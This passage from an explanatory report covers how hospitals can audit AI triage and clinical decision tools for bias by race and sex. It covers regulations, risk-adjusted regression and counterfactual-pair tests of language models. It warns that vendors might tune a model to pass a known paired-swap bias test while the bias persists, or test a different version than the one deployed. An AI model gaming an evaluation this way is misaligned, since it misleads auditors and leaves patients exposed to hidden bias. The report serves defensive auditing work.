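Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to audit together, since developers know the system and hospitals know how staff use it. They also want developers to give hospitals a way to test the system independently on their own patients. Independent testing matters because a vendor in charge of the audit can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything.

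The choice of test cases can hide a system's failures. If someone had left patients with abnormal bones out of the hip-fracture test, the system's average would have improved and its worst failure would not have shown up. A triage vendor could likewise test only textbook heart attacks, which almost any system will rate as urgent for both sexes. Bias is more likely to show in ambiguous cases, where a small influence can change the urgency rating.

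The vendor may also test a version the hospital doesn't have, such as its newest model with a carefully written prompt, while the hospital still runs last year's model with the hospital's own instructions. Or the vendor may tune the system to a known test, as Casper and colleagues warned. If a published test swaps "man" and "woman" in a fixed set of cases, the vendor can train the model to answer those pairs identically. The model's answers may still change when first names are swapped, or when "man" and "woman" are swapped in other cases.

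A hospital can guard against much of this by drawing cases at random from its own records, keeping them from the vendor until the test, and running them on the installed system. It can also rerun logged cases several times each. If the new answers differ from the logged ones more often than they differ from each other, the version under test is probably not the one that made the decisions. The contract should allow the auditor to report a bad result, because the vendor may have money at stake. In the Medicare pilot, vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on refused requests. In the first three months, the agency running the pilot sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, without announcing it, over problems that included apparently wrong refusals.

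### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to clinical tools in a 2024 rule. Under HHS's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a hospital must not discriminate through these tools and has an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify those with inputs that measure any of the protected characteristics. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, the rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, but excludes scheduling and billing codes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557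 Final Regulations* (2024) gives the compliance date as May 1, 2025.

These duties remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on decision tools. How strictly HHS will enforce that provision is less certain. Shortly before the deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that the department had removed compliance guidance from its website and gone through a major reorganization.

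The rule requires much less than a bias audit. It sets no test, and according to McDermott the department does not say how often hospitals must check a tool. The duty to identify tools also depends on their inputs. The population-health score that used cost as a measure of need did not take race as an input, so a search for tools that use race would have missed it. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital might never learn of the problem. Tradeoffs describes a study in which a researcher interviewed officials at 13 academic medical centers before the rule took effect. Only four said they had considered racial bias when building or vetting such algorithms.

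Hospitals have relied on a second set of federal rules to learn what inputs a tool uses. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for health-record software, and more than 96% of American hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. They must also identify inputs such as race and sex. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented this requirement as a way for clinicians to find tools that use such inputs and reduce the risk of discrimination.

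That requirement ends on December 28, 2026, when ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, takes effect. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms the date. Nonalgorithmic reports that the rule removes both the 31 facts and the duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the hospital staff who buy and oversee software were the ones who read the descriptions.

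That objection is convincing for auditing, because an auditor needs the description whether or not nurses read it. Hospitals will still have to look for tools that use race or sex, but developers will no longer have to tell them which ones do. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital.

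### What European law permits

European auditors face a different obstacle, because data-protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin and health. Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, in its 2024 text, makes an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, may use such data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Sex and age are not specially protected categories, so auditing for bias by sex or age raises fewer legal difficulties.

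The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and the later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

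The 2024 exception was written for providers, which left hospitals that wanted to run their own audits in a weaker position. The European Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have extended it to organizations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category, so a hospital should check the amended wording before it links decisions to patients' ethnicity. Even with permission to use the data, a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity would have to start asking patients, or infer it and accept the errors described above.

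## Comparing decisions with patients' actual need

To check whether equally sick patients from different groups get the same decision, an auditor needs a measure of how sick they are. Hospitals don't record need directly, so the auditor has to choose a measurable proxy and often use a second model to estimate it for patients who weren't tested.

### A score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited the population-health score that predicted cost, using data from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The score helped decide who joined a program that offered dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their own doctors whether the program would help.

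The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Race was not an input, so the flip rate in an audit with counterfactual pairs would have been zero.

Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They measured need mainly by the number of chronic conditions each patient had in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, they also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

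The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and bias in patients' dealings with doctors.

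Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, puts the problem formally. Write Y* for a patient's true need and Y for the label, which is the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict in its place. The label can be right on average across all patients and still have

average of (Y − Y*) < 0 for Black patients

average of (Y − Y*) > 0 for White patients

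A model trained on such a label can reproduce the error without receiving race, provided that its other inputs are related to race.

### What changing the target did

To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, except that each predicted a different label. None used race as an input. The researchers then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

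| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, so a developer could have defended any of the three targets. But the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled between the first target and the last, and the developer would not have discovered this from an ordinary accuracy check. The manufacturer later removed most of the disparity, also by changing the target, to a combination of predicted cost and predicted health, while keeping the same inputs and training method.

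Doctors could have corrected the score, since they reviewed many of the patients before enrollment. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but this may overstate the correction, because their own test could not distinguish the difference from chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. A hospital that relies on reviewers to catch this kind of error should therefore check whether they do.

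The researchers started from the scores and compared patients' health. An auditor who has only a log of decisions must instead estimate each patient's need and compare the decisions made for patients with the same level of need.

### How adjusting for everything can hide a disparity

A common approach is to compare patients who are alike in every recorded respect, by fitting a regression that adjusts for all the available facts and measuring the remaining gap between groups. Statisticians call this a "kitchen sink" regression. It is a reasonable way to look for disparate treatment, because it tests whether the attribute still matters when everything else is equal, but it can fail badly as a test for disparate impact.

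In an invented example, 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each has a 30% chance of a condition that a CT scan would find. The department scans 80% of the patients who bring a letter from a family doctor and 20% of those who don't. Having a letter is unrelated to how ill a patient is, but 75 patients in group A have one, compared with 25 in group B.

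| | Scanned in group A | Scanned in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a letter | 60 of 75 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 points |
| Patients without a letter | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 0 points |
| All patients, who are at equal risk | 65 of 100 (65%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 30 points |

An analyst who adjusts for the letter finds no gap, even though group B misses out on scans because the department relies on the letter. Jung and colleagues, following Ayres, call this error included-variable bias. Ayres's example is the *Griggs* case, in which adjusting for high-school diplomas would have hidden the effect of the employer's diploma requirement. Such adjustments can also hide deliberate discrimination. An earlier version of the same research, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of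 redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages to borrowers from minority neighborhoods. Adjusting for the borrower's neighborhood would hide this racial discrimination.

Leaving facts out can cause the opposite error. Suppose patients with a letter have a 50% chance of the condition and patients without one have a 10% chance, whichever group they belong to. The 30-point gap is now due to a real difference in need, and an analyst who ignored the letter would report a bias that doesn't exist, an error called omitted-variable bias. The two cases differ only in whether the letter predicts disease, so the analyst should ignore it in the first and use it in the second. Ayres suggested including every fact but capping its influence at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues point out that this level is hard to determine and defend in practice.

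### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose a solution, risk-adjusted regression, that lets each fact count only as far as it predicts need. The method has three steps.

1. Use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, R = Pr(W = 1 | X). W is 1 if the person has the condition that would justify the action, such as a disease that a scan would find. X is the information available to whoever made the decision.
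2. Fit a regression of the decisions on the estimated risk and group membership, and nothing else.
3. Work out how far the result could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

The quantity that the second step aims to measure is

E[Pr(A = 1 | C = j, R) − Pr(A = 1 | C = 1, R)]

Here A is 1 if the person received the action, C is the person's group, and group 1 is the group used for comparison. The expression is the difference between the two groups' chances of receiving the action at the same risk, averaged over everyone's risk. To estimate it, the authors fit a straight line for each group, with the same slope for all groups:

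Pr(A = 1 | C = j, R) = βⱼ + β_R × R

The risk-adjusted disparity is then dⱼ = βⱼ − β₁, the vertical distance between the two lines. With an ordinary least-squares fit, this is the same as

dⱼ = raw gap − β_R × (average risk in group j − average risk in group 1)

In the second version of the CT example, average risk is 40% in group A and 20% in group B, and each extra point of risk raises the scanning rate by 1.5 points. The 20-point difference in risk therefore accounts for all 30 points of the raw gap, and the disparity is zero. In the first version, the groups have the same average risk, so the disparity is the full 30 points.

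The auditor's model may need race or sex as an input even if the audited system should not use it. Jung and colleagues give an example from criminal justice. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model without sex as an input overestimates women's risk and skews any comparison of women and men at equal risk. Giving race to an auditor's model is easier to defend than giving it to a triage system, since the auditor's model is not used to decide anyone's care.

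A simpler alternative, the outcome test, compares how often scans find disease in each group. If they find it more often in one group, doctors may be demanding stronger evidence before they scan that group. But the test can suggest bias even when a hospital is fair. Suppose patients in group A have either a 20% or a 2% risk, patients in group B have either a 40% or a 2% risk, and the hospital scans everyone above 10%. Scans will find disease in 20% of the patients scanned in group A and 40% in group B, even though the hospital applies the same threshold to both. Comparing decisions for patients at the same level of risk avoids this problem.

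### The demonstration on police stops

Jung and colleagues tested their method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who believes that a stopped person is armed may frisk them. The decision to frisk is a clean test case because it has one main purpose, finding weapons, and the records show whether each frisk found one. Officers found a weapon in only 1.7% of frisks.

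Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, compared with 57% of the Black and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians, a raw gap of 13 to 14 percentage points. After adjusting for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk, the gap was 3 to 4 points. After adjusting only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon, it was about 15 points.

The full adjustment shrank the gap because it included facts such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which barely help predict whether someone is armed. These facts worked like the letter in the CT example. The risk-adjusted gap was even larger than the raw gap because White pedestrians were, on average, more likely to be carrying a weapon but less likely to be frisked. Risk had surprisingly little influence on the officers, who frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people.

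Real data cannot show which of these figures is right, so Jung and colleagues also simulated stops for which they knew the true disparity. In the simulation, race had no influence on the decision to frisk, but officers relied on facts that predicted risk poorly. Adjusting for everything gave similar frisk rates for all groups. This correctly indicated that there was no disparate treatment, but it missed a large disparity between groups at equal risk. The risk-adjusted estimate was very close to the true disparity.

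A single average can still hide differences between groups that change with risk. In the real data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but frisked high-risk Black pedestrians more often than high-risk Hispanic ones. A hospital's decisions could follow the same pattern, with one group getting less care than another when mildly ill but more when severely ill. An auditor should therefore plot the decision rate against risk for each group before reporting a single number.

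### Patients nobody tested and signs nobody recorded

Police know whether someone was armed only if they frisked them. Hospitals have the same problem, since scan results exist only for patients who had a scan. Jung and colleagues trained their risk model on the people officers frisked and then applied it to everyone. This works if people with the same recorded facts are equally likely to be armed whether or not an officer frisked them.

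That assumption can fail because doctors see things they don't record. In an invented example, 100 patients have identical records. Forty look ill, and 20 of those have the disease. The other 60 look well, and three of those have it. The doctor scans only the 40 who look ill and finds 20 cases, so a model trained on the scan results will give all 100 patients a 50% risk. The true risk is 23% overall and 5% among the 60 who weren't scanned. If doctors scan one group freely and another only when patients look ill, the model's error will differ between the groups and distort the comparison.

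The third step of the method deals with both problems together, because each matters only through the errors it causes in the risk estimates. The auditor assumes that the estimates are wrong by no more than some average amount, ε:

(1/n) × Σ |estimated risk − true risk| ≤ ε

An algorithm then finds the smallest and largest disparities possible if the true risks stay within this limit. Suppose a hospital scans group A 10 points more often than group B, the estimated average risks are equal, and each extra point of risk adds one point to the scanning rate. If the true risk were 5 points higher than estimated for everyone in group A and 5 points lower for everyone in group B, the difference in risk would justify the whole gap, so an average error of 5 points would be enough to overturn the finding.

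The auditor still has to decide how large an error is plausible. Jung and colleagues removed 20 items describing the circumstances of each stop, such as whether the person fit a description, from the police data and estimated everyone's risk again. The estimates changed by 0.7 percentage points on average. With errors of that size, the disparity would still be at least 7.5 points for both Black and Hispanic pedestrians, so missing information is unlikely to explain all of it.

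This reasoning assumes that the information officers never recorded matters no more than the 20 items the researchers deleted. That may be too optimistic in an emergency department, where a nurse's first look at a patient can matter more than most of what is on the form. A hospital auditor could set a stricter standard by deleting more important items, such as the vital signs.

Unrecorded information is less of a problem when auditing an AI system than when auditing a clinician. If the hospital has logged everything the system received, the auditor has all the information behind its recommendation. Missing test results are still a problem, and can be a worse one. If a system never recommends a scan below a certain level of risk, there may be no results at all for patients below that level, and the auditor has to estimate their risk using a model based on patients who are unlike them. When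 clinicians override the system, observations they didn't record affect who gets tested, so the auditor again lacks some of the information behind the decision.

### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

None of this protects an auditor who has chosen the wrong outcome. If someone had audited the population-health score using future cost as the measure of need, they would have found almost no disparity, because Black and White patients with the same expected cost had about the same score. The sensitivity analysis would have made this false result look secure. Deleting some inputs and estimating cost again tests how much the cost predictions depend on those inputs, but not how well cost reflects illness.

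An auditor could in principle choose an ε large enough to cover that distance too, but cannot know how large it should be if the data contain only costs. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. An auditor should look for a similar check, preferably one less affected than the label by how much care a patient has received. Even then the check may be imperfect, because patients whom doctors rarely see also have fewer diagnoses and blood tests on record.

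Some decisions have no outcome that an auditor can use. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an outcome, and that the outcome can be hard even to define when a decision serves several purposes. Pain relief is a difficult case because no later test shows how much pain a patient was in. An auditor of opioid decisions would have to rely on pain scores, which depend on what patients say and what staff write down.

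### A test of doctors' decisions

In *Drivers of Racial Differences in C-Sections*, Corredor-Waldron, Currie and Schnell (2024) applied much the same idea to doctors, using records of nearly one million New Jersey births from 2008 to 2017. They trained a model to predict each mother's chance of a C-section from medical facts such as her age, obesity, an earlier C-section or a baby in the breech position. They then compared Black and non-Hispanic White mothers in 394,377 deliveries with no C-section scheduled in advance. They chose these deliveries partly because a mother who wants the operation can usually arrange it beforehand.

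Doctors performed C-sections on 21.1% of the Black mothers and 16.9% of the White mothers. The relative difference changed as the researchers added adjustments one by one.

| Adjustment added | How much likelier Black mothers were to have a C-section |
|---|---|
| Date and day of the week only | 24.8% |
| Predicted medical risk | 37.0% |
| Insurance, marital status and education | 26.2% |
| Hospital | 21.0% |
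| Individual doctor | 20.1% |

As with the police stops, adjusting for risk alone widened the gap. Black mothers had a lower predicted risk on average, largely because they were younger. The later adjustments narrowed the gap but also changed what it measured. The last figure shows that the same doctor treated medically similar mothers differently, but it leaves out any disparity that arises because Black mothers give birth in hospitals that operate more readily on everyone. For an audit of disparate impact, 37.0% is the more relevant figure.

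However, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues trained their risk model on the C-sections that doctors performed, so it predicts what doctors do, which may differ from what mothers need. If doctors operate too readily on women with obesity, which is more common among the Black mothers, the model counts those operations as medically justified and the study understates the disparity. The study would overstate the disparity if Black mothers had real risks that the birth records don't include, which is also possible.

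To test for unrecorded risks, the researchers compared deliveries that coincided with another mother's scheduled C-section, when operating rooms and staff were scarce, with deliveries that did not. The gap between Black and White mothers' C-section rates disappeared when capacity was scarce. If Black mothers had a greater need for surgery, the gap should have widened, because doctors should have cut back mainly on operations for White mothers. Among the fifth of mothers with the lowest predicted risk, the rate fell from 8.0% to almost zero for Black mothers and from 4.8% to 1.6% for White mothers. Among the fifth with the highest risk, it fell by about the same amount for both groups.

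Corredor-Waldron and colleagues cite evidence that Black mothers are, if anything, less likely to ask for C-sections, which counts against the possibility that the gap closed because they asked more often during labor and busy doctors refused. Health outcomes also suggest that many of the extra operations were unnecessary. When scarce capacity reduced C-sections among low-risk mothers, fewer of their babies went to intensive care.

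This is better evidence against unrecorded need than a sensitivity analysis can give, because it uses how doctors behaved when circumstances changed and doesn't require guessing how much information is missing. Few audits will have a similar change to study. The comparison also cannot show why doctors operated more readily on low-risk Black mothers when they had the capacity. Corredor-Waldron told Scientific American that the reason could be impatience, differences in communication or culture, or a mistaken perception of risk, but that the team lacked the data to tell.

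## Giving the system the same patient with one attribute changed

Corredor-Waldron and colleagues compared different women, so they could never be certain that the Black and White mothers were equally in need of surgery. A counterfactual pair avoids this problem because its two versions describe the same patient in all but one attribute. If an AI system makes different decisions for the two versions, the cause must be either the changed attribute or the system's own variation from one run to the next.

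### Building the pairs

The auditor first needs realistic cases. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews took 9,368 from the records of a Boston emergency department, each with the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and medications. They spread the sample across the five triage levels and eight kinds of complaint so that each had enough cases to compare. This overrepresented the most urgent patients, who made up 16.8% of the sample but 5.9% of the department's eligible visits, so the audit's rates don't predict how often the same errors would occur in a real department.

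The auditor next removes cases in which the attribute matters clinically. Young and Matthews left the sex-specific complaints unpaired but kept chest pain, although coronary disease is more common in men than in women of the same age. A developer could cite that fact to defend a difference in triage. The auditor should decide in advance, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do, whether to accept such a defense.

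The second version is easy to write when the case is a form. Young and Matthews's template put the patient's name, age and sex on one line, so a program could change only "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "DeShawn, 59-year-old male". The hospital's records contain no names, so Young and Matthews drew first names from lists of 20 for each combination of sex and race, and kept the race the same within each pair. An ordinary clinical note is harder to rewrite because the patient's sex may also appear in pronouns, a mention of a husband or a list of past operations. An auditor model can make all these changes, but it might also change a clinical detail, such as turning "crushing" chest pain into "sharp" chest pain.

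Templates can also produce faulty test questions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added each of six descriptions of race and sex to the start of 150 medical exam questions and gave them to six models. The answer differed from the answer to the plain question in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. But when a question didn't open with the patient's age, the program wrote in an age of 45, even if the patient was a newborn. It also introduced a 45-year-old Black man at the start of a question about research statistics. Purkayastha and colleagues therefore call their method a stress test, not a clean causal experiment. Some answers may also have changed simply because of the extra sentence, since each version was compared with a question that had no description at all.

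A simple check catches most such errors. The auditor deletes every reference to the attribute from both versions and confirms that the remaining text is identical, and a clinician checks a sample of the pairs for medically implausible patients. The auditor then runs both versions with the same settings, counts how many pairs get different decisions, and records which version gets the worse one.

### Flip rates and direction in EQUITRIAGE

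Young and Matthews gave their cases to five language models under four different prompts and collected 374,275 usable answers. When the prompt was an ordinary instruction to assign a triage level, the models' flip rates for the 9,346 pairs ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. The table divides the flips by direction, using the flip rates and female-to-male ratios they report.

| Model | Pairs that flipped | Female version rated less urgent | Male version rated less urgent | Net difference against women |
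|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points |

Nemotron changed its answer far more often than any other model, but only slightly more of its changes went against men than against women. DeepSeek changed its answer about a quarter as often, and 68% of its changes went against women. A hospital that chose between the two by flip rate alone would pick DeepSeek, which has the stronger bias against women. Nemotron would still be a poor choice for triage, because it changes its answer so often that it is unreliable for all patients.

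Only DeepSeek and Gemini rated women's cases as less urgent more often than chance would explain. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the difference between the two directions could be due to chance. Young and Matthews describe Nemotron's tilt against men as small, which is true relative to its flip rate, but its net tilt is about as large as Gemini's against women. An auditor should therefore report the net difference along with the ratio, since a ratio can look harmless when the number of flips is very large.

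The bias varied with the patient's complaint and age. In chest pain, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was almost 5 to 1. Gemini's overall ratio rose with age, from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those 65 and over. Young and Matthews note that this reverses a well-known pattern in human care, in which younger women with heart attacks fare worst compared with men of their age. An auditor who looked only for biases already documented in clinicians could have missed it. The rise with age also weakens the clinical defense, because the difference in heart disease between men and women narrows with age, although the age figures cover all complaints, not just chest pain.

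The written cases leave out things a triage nurse can see, such as how hard a patient is breathing, and a lower urgency rating in a written case is not the same as harm to a patient. None of the five models was among the most capable available by late 2026.

### Separating the name from the sex

Each pair in the main test changed both the sex and the first name, so either could have caused a flip. Young and Matthews therefore ran DeepSeek and Gemini again with one change at a time. One version kept the name and changed the sex, which produced patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another kept the sex and replaced the name with another from the same group, such as Aaliyah for Keisha.

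| Change | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: female-to-male ratio | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Sex only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same sex and race | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

In DeepSeek, changing the patient's sex alone produced a bias against women, and changing the name to match made it stronger. In Gemini, the bias appeared only when the sex and name changed together. Young and Matthews conclude that two models can show the same bias for opposite reasons, so a fix that works on one may fail on the other.

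The conclusion about DeepSeek is more secure than the one about Gemini. For Gemini, the researchers ran the original cases on one hosting service and the cases with only the name or only the sex changed on another, then compared the answers. Each single change gave a flip rate of 18% or 19%, well above the rate for changing both at once. The switch of service may have caused many of those flips, which would make it hard to tell what the name or the sex contributed.

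### Asking for reasoning or fairness

Better instructions may not correct such biases. Young and Matthews tried a prompt that told the model to think step by step through the complaint, the vital signs and the resources the patient would need. All five models then agreed less with the hospital's nurses, and four of them flipped more often. DeepSeek's flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. Its female-to-male ratio moved closer to parity, from 2.15 to 1.35, but because it flipped so much more often, the net difference against women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

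Gemini put 93% of all cases in the most urgent category under this prompt. Its flip rate hardly changed, but a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer has little opportunity to discriminate. An auditor who sees a result this extreme should also read some answers by hand to check that the scoring program is picking out the right number from the longer text. The experiment tested one wording on models that don't normally reason before they answer, so it is weak evidence about models trained to do so.

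Another prompt included an instruction not to let age, sex, race or name influence the answer. It reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing its accuracy, and had almost no effect on DeepSeek. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and its small tilt against women became one of about 4 points against men. A hospital that adds a fairness instruction to its software therefore needs to test the software again.

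### Removing the attribute

The fourth prompt was blind. A program deleted the patient's name, age and sex and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Gemini's flip rate dropped from 11.7% to 0.5%, and DeepSeek's ratio went from 2.15 to 1.00. These results are little evidence that blinding works, because they were almost guaranteed: the program deleted the only line in which the two versions differed, so the model received the same text twice. Any remaining flips are run-to-run variation, and the model has no female or male version to favor.

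DeepSeek gave different answers to 11.9% of pairs of identical cases, nearly the same rate as when the patient's sex and name differed. Its bias against women therefore shows up only in the direction in which its answers changed.

Blinding also removed age, which matters in triage, and all five models agreed less with the nurses when age was missing. Young and Matthews therefore tested DeepSeek and Gemini on a version that removed only name and sex. Gemini's ratio was 0.95, but DeepSeek's was 1.25. Since DeepSeek's ratio was 1.00 when age was also removed, they concluded that age, perhaps in combination with the symptoms, accounted for the rest of its bias.

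That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two ratios come from different comparisons. The 1.00 comes from comparing two identical blinded cases, and the 1.25 from comparing a blinded case with the original, in which DeepSeek could see the patient's name and sex. A model that rates women as less urgent when it knows their sex would produce a difference in the second comparison even if it had no bias once the name and sex were removed.

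Blinding can still fail, because a note without a name or sex can contain proxies for a patient's attributes. A prescription for contraceptive pills means the patient is probably a woman, and a home address can suggest race. Counterfactual pairs can't detect the effect of these proxies because both versions contain them, so an auditor has to vary the proxy itself. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) did this with 32 features of emergency patients, each written in a favorable and an unfavorable form, and found discriminatory triage decisions.

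Removing every proxy isn't a solution either, because many are medically useful. Contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, so a triage model's input should include them when a patient is short of breath. To find out whether a blinded system still treats women and men unequally, the auditor has to compare real patients with equal need, as Jung and colleagues do with their risk-adjusted method.

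### Labels for race, housing, sexuality and income

The largest test to change a patient's race, which *EQUITRIAGE* never did, is by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers took 1,000 emergency cases, gave each one 32 different patient backgrounds, and ran every version through nine language models. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

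According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and held after correction for multiple comparisons. Income had a different effect. The models recommended extra scans for high-income patients and, Mount Sinai reports, more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

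Extra care can harm patients, because an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure them and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can distract doctors from a physical illness. Some of the labels are also medically relevant. A doctor may have good reason to ask about mental health when a patient has nowhere to live, so part of that difference could be defensible. Such a reason is much harder to find for the label "Black" in an otherwise identical case.

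Two later tests reused the method. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran 500 of the cases through GPT-5 and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o, with worse results on several measures. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use every day. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 labels, but it flagged many marginalized groups for mental health screening three to ten times as often as patients with no label. Medicine has largely codified the decisions on which OpenEvidence was consistent, so clear guidelines may make a label less likely to change a model's answer.

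### The pain-management audit

Young and Matthews varied both race and sex in their November 2026 audit of pain treatment. They presented each case with eight patients (Black, White, Hispanic and Asian women and men) and compared the results for the other seven with those for the White man. Half of the design stated the patient's race and sex, and the other half gave only a name, because a model might answer more carefully when the prompt says "Black" than when it says "Jamal". They tested 17 models in 24 configurations and analyzed 58,080 answers to six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study.

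In a pilot, when the case included the patient's own pain score, the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit with those cases would have found no bias because the models weren't making a judgment, so the researchers replaced the score with a description of how the patient behaved.

Overall, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in the pain rating were shown to be smaller than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. Six differences were significant under a weaker correction within single models. All six favored Black patients and appeared when the case stated the patient's race. For example, one version of DeepSeek offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Young and Matthews suggest that safety training may have taught models to take extra care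 when race is stated explicitly, but they didn't test this.

One of Google's Gemma models rated pain slightly higher for all seven other groups than for White men. The researchers had used two names for each group, and most of the difference came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. Cases with the other, Todd Walsh, got ratings much like those of the other groups. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have mistakenly reported that the model took White men's pain less seriously. The effect was about a tenth of a point and could be chance, but it is a good reason to use several names per group.

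The choice of model affected the recommended dose much more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% in one model to 93% in another. Running one Gemma model on a different serving system and at a different numerical precision raised its share of high-dose answers by about 24 percentage points.

### Where the audits agree and clash

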